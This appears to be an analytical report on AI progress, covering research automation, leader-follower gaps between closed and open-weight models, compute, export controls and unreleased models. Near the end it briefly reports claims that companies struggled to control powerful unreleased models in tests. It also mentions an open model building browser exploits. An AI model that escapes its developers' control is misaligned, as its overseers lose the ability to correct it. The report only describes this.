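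The estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues, who belong to a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before, and even in its most aggressive model the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier pace, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

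A 1.7-fold speed-up is compatible with r above or below 1. While AI is taking over more of the research, R rises quickly and progress speeds up even if r is 0.8. Once there is nothing left to automate, progress slows if r is 0.8 but keeps speeding up if r is 1.2. Several of the forecasts extrapolate the recent trend, which is reasonable for a year or so but can't show whether r is above or below 1.

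Cunningham and colleagues test this more directly using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that growth sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Dividing 9 by 15 gives an f·r of roughly 0.6, and p would also be about 0.6 with d at 1. They add that the figure has been rising. Their work was published in September, before METR's report.

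Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this calculation leaves out better-designed experiments. With their efficiency trend added, the loop would sustain itself over most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, if AI directs every experiment and no research spending goes to people. If people still received a third of the spending, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. The estimates therefore suggest that the feedback was too weak to accelerate on its own in 2026 but could become strong enough once people are no longer needed.

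### Can small developers catch up?

All of this concerns a leader that improves its software. Leaders also spend more on training, and there the returns diminish steeply. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will for this reason end up with models almost as good as the best. They measure a model by its *loss*, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. With training compute C, meaning the total number of calculations, the loss is about

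L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is the part that no model can get rid of. Tenfold compute removes only 30 percent of the rest.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that spends $1,000 on every model with a leader that starts at the same level and raises its spending 3.57-fold each year. Better chips and algorithms help both, multiplying what a dollar buys by about 3.9 a year. Their formulas give the following:

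| Years | Leader's spending per model | Gap in loss | Follower's time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The absolute gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks ("convergence"), because the leader has little left to gain. But the follower's time lag keeps growing, by almost half a year every year. The leader could not sustain this growth in spending for twenty years, since its last model would cost about as much as the whole world produces in a year. Slower growth in spending would help the follower.

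A small gap in loss can still matter in practice. Gundlach and colleagues measure how much ordinary text an ideal judge must read to tell, with 95 percent confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The amount, in word fragments, is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. That is 13 fragments when the gap is at its peak and about 220 after twenty years, which is still only a few paragraphs. Small differences also add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake 37 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time. When Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks of several steps, they likewise found that the leader's advantage lasted longer the more steps there were.

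Their market data are mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million word fragments to use, the best came remarkably close to the best at any price. But a model that is cheap to use may have been very expensive to develop, so this is better evidence that customers can get near-best models at low prices than that small developers can keep up. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing.

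The most doubtful assumption about whether a lead lasts is that everyone gets the same better algorithms. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) shows how much these algorithms matter. With the returns typical of language models, cutting the loss by about a third would take 3,000 times as much computing power if efficiency stood still. If efficiency doubled every six months, it would take well under a decade. If the leader in the example keeps its algorithms secret and the small developer benefits only from better chips, the gap in loss peaks at 0.55 instead of 0.20, after almost six years, and later halves only about every thirteen years. A leader whose AI makes the discoveries may find it easier to keep them secret than one whose researchers publish papers and change jobs.

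Gundlach and colleagues also limit their claim to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Models that learn by trial and error, or from data that other models generate, can acquire skills that no such text contains, so the 1.7 does not limit how far they can improve.

### Train once, deploy many

Epoch AI makes the case for increasing returns. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Twice the chips therefore run twice as many copies, and they can also train a better model, which gets more done with each chip. If T is the compute for training and I the compute for running the model, then

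output ∝ I·T^c

where c says how much running compute one can save by training more. Techniques that trade one for the other suggest a c of about 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, a developer with twice as much of both produces four times as much.

This becomes cumulative advantage if the output pays for more chips. In Epoch's simplest example, AI makes the chips, half of them go to training, and c is 1. The stock of chips then eventually grows at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power 1.5, so p is well above 1 even if no one discovers a better algorithm.

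The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to leads of different sizes. Epoch acknowledges that the trade-off between training and running holds only over a few orders of magnitude, and that for any given task, more training eventually stops helping. In the example from Gundlach and colleagues, the leader outspends the follower 340,000-fold after ten years, far outside that range. Epoch's formula is the better guide when one large company has two or three times as many chips as another. By that formula, the leader's output could be four to nine times as high.

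The company may not be able to turn that output into a growing lead. Epoch's calculation ignores prices, which fall when a company greatly increases the supply of its services. A leader also has to buy its chips from manufacturers that can't double production at will and that also sell to its rivals. No one has properly tested either argument against the record of actual companies. Gundlach and colleagues are probably right that older AI abilities become cheap for everyone, but that does little to stop the leader from staying ahead in new ones.

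### When three months is a long time

Even if no one's lead grows in time, faster progress makes it larger in every other way. If capability doubles every D months, a follower L months behind faces a ratio gap of

2^(L/D)

A follower three months behind the leader faces a 1.4-fold capability gap if capability doubles every six months, a twofold gap if it doubles every three months, and an eightfold gap if it doubles every month. To keep the gap at 1.4-fold with monthly doubling, the follower would have to cut its lag to two weeks.

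The effect already appears in the efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured. A model three months behind the leader would have been about 14 percent less efficient at the pace before December 2025, but is half as efficient at the pace since then. Growth in final scores has not sped up, so by that measure the same model is still about 13 percent behind.

Whether the lag shrinks as progress accelerates depends on how followers catch up. If they rely on their own AI, and it improves in the same way as the leader's, the lag stays the same. If they wait for papers, new employees or a chance to study the leader's products, they depend on people, who don't work faster just because AI does. The lag could even grow if a leader stops releasing its best models and leaves its rivals nothing to copy.

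### Could such a lead be decisive?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the lag between the first project and the second with the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In earlier races, the lag ran from months to several years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. If AI makes the transition in days or weeks, the leader will probably finish it before any other project starts it. If it takes decades, several projects will advance together. For durations in between, either outcome is possible.

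The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubted that one project could get so far ahead. He argued that most progress comes from many small innovations scattered across the economy, and that a team that tried to do without everyone else's would fall behind. He also thought that the gains from new ways of producing things had spread more widely over time, so that the first countries to industrialise had a smaller lead over the rest than the first farmers had over hunters. The objection is somewhat weaker if a single company can run the equivalent of a million researchers, since it could then make many of the small innovations itself. It still applies to everything outside software, such as the chips, power stations and factories that the leader needs from others.

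Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019) that a gradual transition to advanced AI, lasting years, could still give the leader a decisive advantage over its rivals. At most times in modern history, an army with weapons from thirty years in the future would have beaten any rival. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-year lead is worth as much as a thirty-year lead used to be. His argument assumes that followers stay roughly the same number of years behind as progress speeds up, and it is weakest where they can steal or buy what the leader has.

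Davidson extends this from weapons to the whole economy by asking whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. With a constant lag, the leader's share of world output would keep growing only if p were above 1 for the economy as a whole. The feedback would therefore have to extend beyond software to the production of robots and energy, where building takes time however good the designs are.

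In all these arguments, the size of a decisive gap is a guess. If it is a hundredfold, as in Sytsma's simulations, a three-month lag would be enough only if capability doubled every two weeks, and a one-year lag only if it doubled about every eight weeks. Nothing measured so far has grown that fast. An advantage also has to last long enough for its owner to use it, and the owner has to want to use it. The United States, for example, did not try to conquer the world during its four years as the only nuclear power.

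Theft could shorten the lag when it matters most. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. If the leader's software becomes twice as good every month, a follower that steals a fresh copy once a month never falls more than twofold behind, even if its own research would leave it eightfold behind. The follower would still need enough chips to run what it stole.

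## The gap between leading AI models and their followers

When AI progress speeds up, how much a follower loses depends on its time lag, which several organisations now measure regularly. Most of them compare *closed* models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. The best closed models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

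A follower's lag is the time between a leader first reaching a given test score and the follower matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag for releases since May 2024, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from the release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score to the release of the open model's weights.

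| Open-weight model | Weights came out | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

Ergo is the best American open-weight model, but it came out a month after the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its lag doesn't show how far behind open models are as a whole. The other four show no clear trend.

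The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September, 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, though Kimi's score hadn't changed. If a new open-weight leader arrived every 100 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the lag would climb from 64 days to 164 before each new release and average 114. Measuring only on release days would give a lag of about two months, when the average over all days is nearly four.

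Leaders also advance in jumps, so a small difference in score can make a large difference in lag. On 3 December, the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, 14 more than Ergo's 323. Claude Fable 5 had already reached Ergo's score in June, so Ergo was 177 days behind, 84 days more than Kimi.

All these figures measure time that has already passed. A lag of 93 days means that a leading model reached Kimi's current level 93 days ago. Moonshot may need more or less time than that to reach the level of Fable 5.2.

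### Has the lag narrowed?

The lag in general ability has changed little. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months on its Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, repeated the comparison for the period from January 2026 and found a lag of four months. The gap in points grew from about 7 to 8. The timing of one or two releases could explain a change that small.

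Followers are further behind in some skills than in others. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on hacking and related tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on these tasks in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

The best evidence that the lag is narrowing comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested models' hacking skills in a similar way in 2025 and 2026. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind. It did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier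 on 70 short tasks, and about as well as a model almost seven months older on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulations.

AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Barry later estimated a longer lag, perhaps because the jump lengthened it again or just because the two organisations use different tests.

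Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by comparing the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long a skilled person would take. At a 50 percent success rate, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so the lag is about 4.4 months. But Mozilla estimates that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely if open models are improving quickly because their developers learn from the leaders, since there is less to learn as the gap closes. Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified.

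Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue against drawing any single trend. Researchers design a benchmark to separate the best models of the day, and developers then improve their models until nearly all of them do well on it. A leader that already scores 95 percent can gain at most 5 points, so any follower still improving will close in. When researchers replace the old benchmark with one that only the newest closed models can do, the gap opens again. The trend an analyst finds can therefore depend on how old the benchmark is.

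Cloutier and colleagues instead divide the history of language models into three eras and test each era's models on that era's benchmarks. The first era was about making models bigger, the second about models that reason at length before answering, and the third about agents. In each era, a developer of closed models took the lead, and others then worked out how. In each new era, open models matched the first closed model in half the time it had taken in the era before.

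Three eras allow only two comparisons, though, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks partly by judgement. By the time an open model matches the first leading model of an era, the leaders have usually released a better one, so catching up with the first model sooner doesn't guarantee a shorter lag behind the latest.

The lag in general ability has stayed at roughly two to six months since 2024. It has widened by a month on Epoch's index and narrowed on AISI's hacking tests, at least up to the middle of 2026. It has halved twice by the SemiAnalysis method.

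### Cheaper access for followers, better performance for leaders

Two developers that follow the same growth law keep the same time lag, so a steady lag would be unsurprising if these followers were as well funded as the leaders, but they have much less money. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

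The cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling, which helps followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that labels images with 93 percent accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips became cheaper and better algorithms needed fewer calculations.

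Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising training efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance. If efficiency rises tenfold, a developer with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $100 million. But a developer with $100 million can train one that would have cost $1 billion, so it is still ahead.

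The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves accuracy and followers can catch up. A small lead may still matter a great deal in direct contests such as financial trading or a lawsuit, where the slightly better side wins. Leaders have also raised their spending much faster than others, which widens the gap in performance. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

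By a rough calculation, a follower with the same software as the leader and a tenth of its computing power should be about 15 months behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. The efficiency of training software has doubled about as often since GPT-2. If a developer benefits from both, its effective computing power doubles every four and a half months and grows tenfold in 15 months.

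The measured lag is closer to four months, in which effective computing power grows only about 1.9-fold. If the scores are a fair measure of ability, followers are making up for the remaining factor of about five in some other way. For example, Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, its first reasoning model, though the o1 figure is a guess. R1 was only 130 days behind o1.

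### How knowledge leaks

Followers can work out what leaders have done from research papers, conversations and the products themselves. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Just knowing that such a model was possible probably helped.

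Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. A company that knew exactly how to copy a new model would still need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could look up what works. Leaders also get ideas from their followers' papers.

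Leading AI developers now publish less. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues judged that efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through people changing jobs.

The size of that effect is unknown, and it may help the leaders more than the followers. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as the French developer Mistral, but the richest companies also hire from everyone else. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

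A company can start from a finished model if its weights have been released, so no developer has to be further behind than the best open-weight model. Licences seldom prevent this. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek's models among those that anyone may modify and sell. However, Moonshot requires companies with more than $20 million in revenue to make a separate agreement before selling access to Kimi K3.

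Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch experiment in which GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, used security fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. Until recently, building such attacks took considerable expertise, or special access to a leading closed model. But a developer can't learn how to train the next model from downloaded weights alone. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included a full account of the training data.

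*Distillation*, training one AI model on the outputs of another, is the channel with the clearest effect. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs matched other models' scores on a science test with several times less initial training, and on a mathematics test with over a hundred times less. These figures exaggerate the general benefit, because distillation may transfer a narrow skill much better than broad ability. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from broader tests that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That is close to the factor of five left unexplained above, though both numbers are rough.

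Smaller distilled models lose more of the original's performance. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5 percent. Among versions of Alibaba's Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Followers still need to do much of their own training by trial and error, especially for long tasks. Distillation mainly helps a follower keep up, so the follower would need something else to get ahead. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs.

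### Who has the computing power

The United States has received 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 percent. The American share is rising and was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to an Epoch estimate reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

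The companies that own the chips often don't train the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies, while Google rents out much of its own. The table combines ownership estimates from Epoch AI with usage estimates from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, mostly for the end of 2025.

| Companies | Share of the world's AI computing power |
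|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | own 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 |
| Google alone | owns about 25% |
| OpenAI | uses 10–15% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta | together use probably less than half |

OpenAI's share was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had significantly less, but probably over a million.

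Companies with computing power on this scale often overtake each other. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to Astra's 169. No open-weight developer has come close to taking first place, which supports Epoch's view that computing power matters most.

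Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand their computing power faster than the world total has grown because their sales and funding have risen so quickly. This is cumulative advantage, since better models bring in money that pays for the chips to train the next ones. But once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they can't expand much faster than manufacturers can make new ones.

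Followers can weaken this loop without catching up, by offering a slightly worse model at a much lower price. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro (which didn't get as far). Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, were open-weight in August 2026. This ranking overstates the popularity of open-weight models, because most customers of Anthropic and OpenAI probably buy from them directly. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, so cheap rivals have not stopped it growing.

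### What export controls do to the gap

American export controls keep China's AI developers from buying the best chips, and Chinese manufacturers can't yet replace them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. The controls also restrict the equipment Huawei would need to expand. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. It has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and will probably remain far behind until at least 2028.

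Some chips get through anyway. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of computer servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling could explain the difference, though the records don't prove it. Chinese companies can also legally rent computing power abroad.

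Export controls limit China's access to computing power but do little to stop ideas from spreading, which may be why China's lag has not grown much so far. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the overall gap in computing power had been fairly stable, and thought it unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. If the American share of new chips continues to rise, followers will have to save even more computing power through distillation and copying to keep their lag from growing. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening.

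### What public scores miss

Public scores probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests, and Epoch AI suspects that distilled models often do worse outside them. Average scores also hide large differences between tasks. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on command-line tasks, while OpenAI's best model scored 88.8. But Kimi K3 was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5 on professional work graded by experts. By the usual Elo formula, the experts would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time. When models had to find several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89 percent of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 percent.

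A more serious problem is that the leaders' best models may not be public. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to control them in tests. Many employees doubt that the companies can release these models safely. The article appeared on 24 November, two weeks after Fable 5.2 came out, so even the newest public model may have been well behind the unreleased ones.

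The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test scores, but some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

The gap between internal and public models may have grown quickly. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release but that its staff used heavily for coding and producing data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many tasks, though smaller than the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos earlier in the year.

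Companies may also release a model but withhold some of its abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said only trusted testers would have access to the model's strongest hacking abilities at first. Tests of the public version could therefore miss the skills in which the leader is furthest ahead.

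To compare when two developers reached a level, rather than when the public got access to it, one has to allow for the time each kept its model private:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Suppose Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 four months before releasing it, and Moonshot had finished Kimi K3.1 Pro one month before publishing the weights. The public lag is 64 days, but the true lag would be about 154 days. These delays are invented, since outsiders rarely know the real ones. If both companies waited equally long, the public lag would equal the true lag.

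The public lag could vanish while the true lag grew. If leaders stopped releasing better models tomorrow, followers that kept up their pace would match the last public one in about four months, and public rankings would show no gap. But followers could no longer train on output from the leaders' newest models or study how those models behave, which is probably their most useful way to learn from the leaders. Meanwhile, the leaders could keep using their private models for research. Staff who changed jobs would still take ideas with them, and a rival might steal the weights.

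Keeping a model private also delays the spread of dangerous abilities. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, because once anyone can download a model, its safeguards are easy to remove. But defenders can use that time well only if they have access to the best models or know what those models can do.

Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI now favour keeping future models inside the companies. A company that did so would lose the revenue from selling access to its best model, and it needs revenue to pay for computing power. Mills describes a compromise in which companies keep the models private but use them to offer products for business, science and mathematics.
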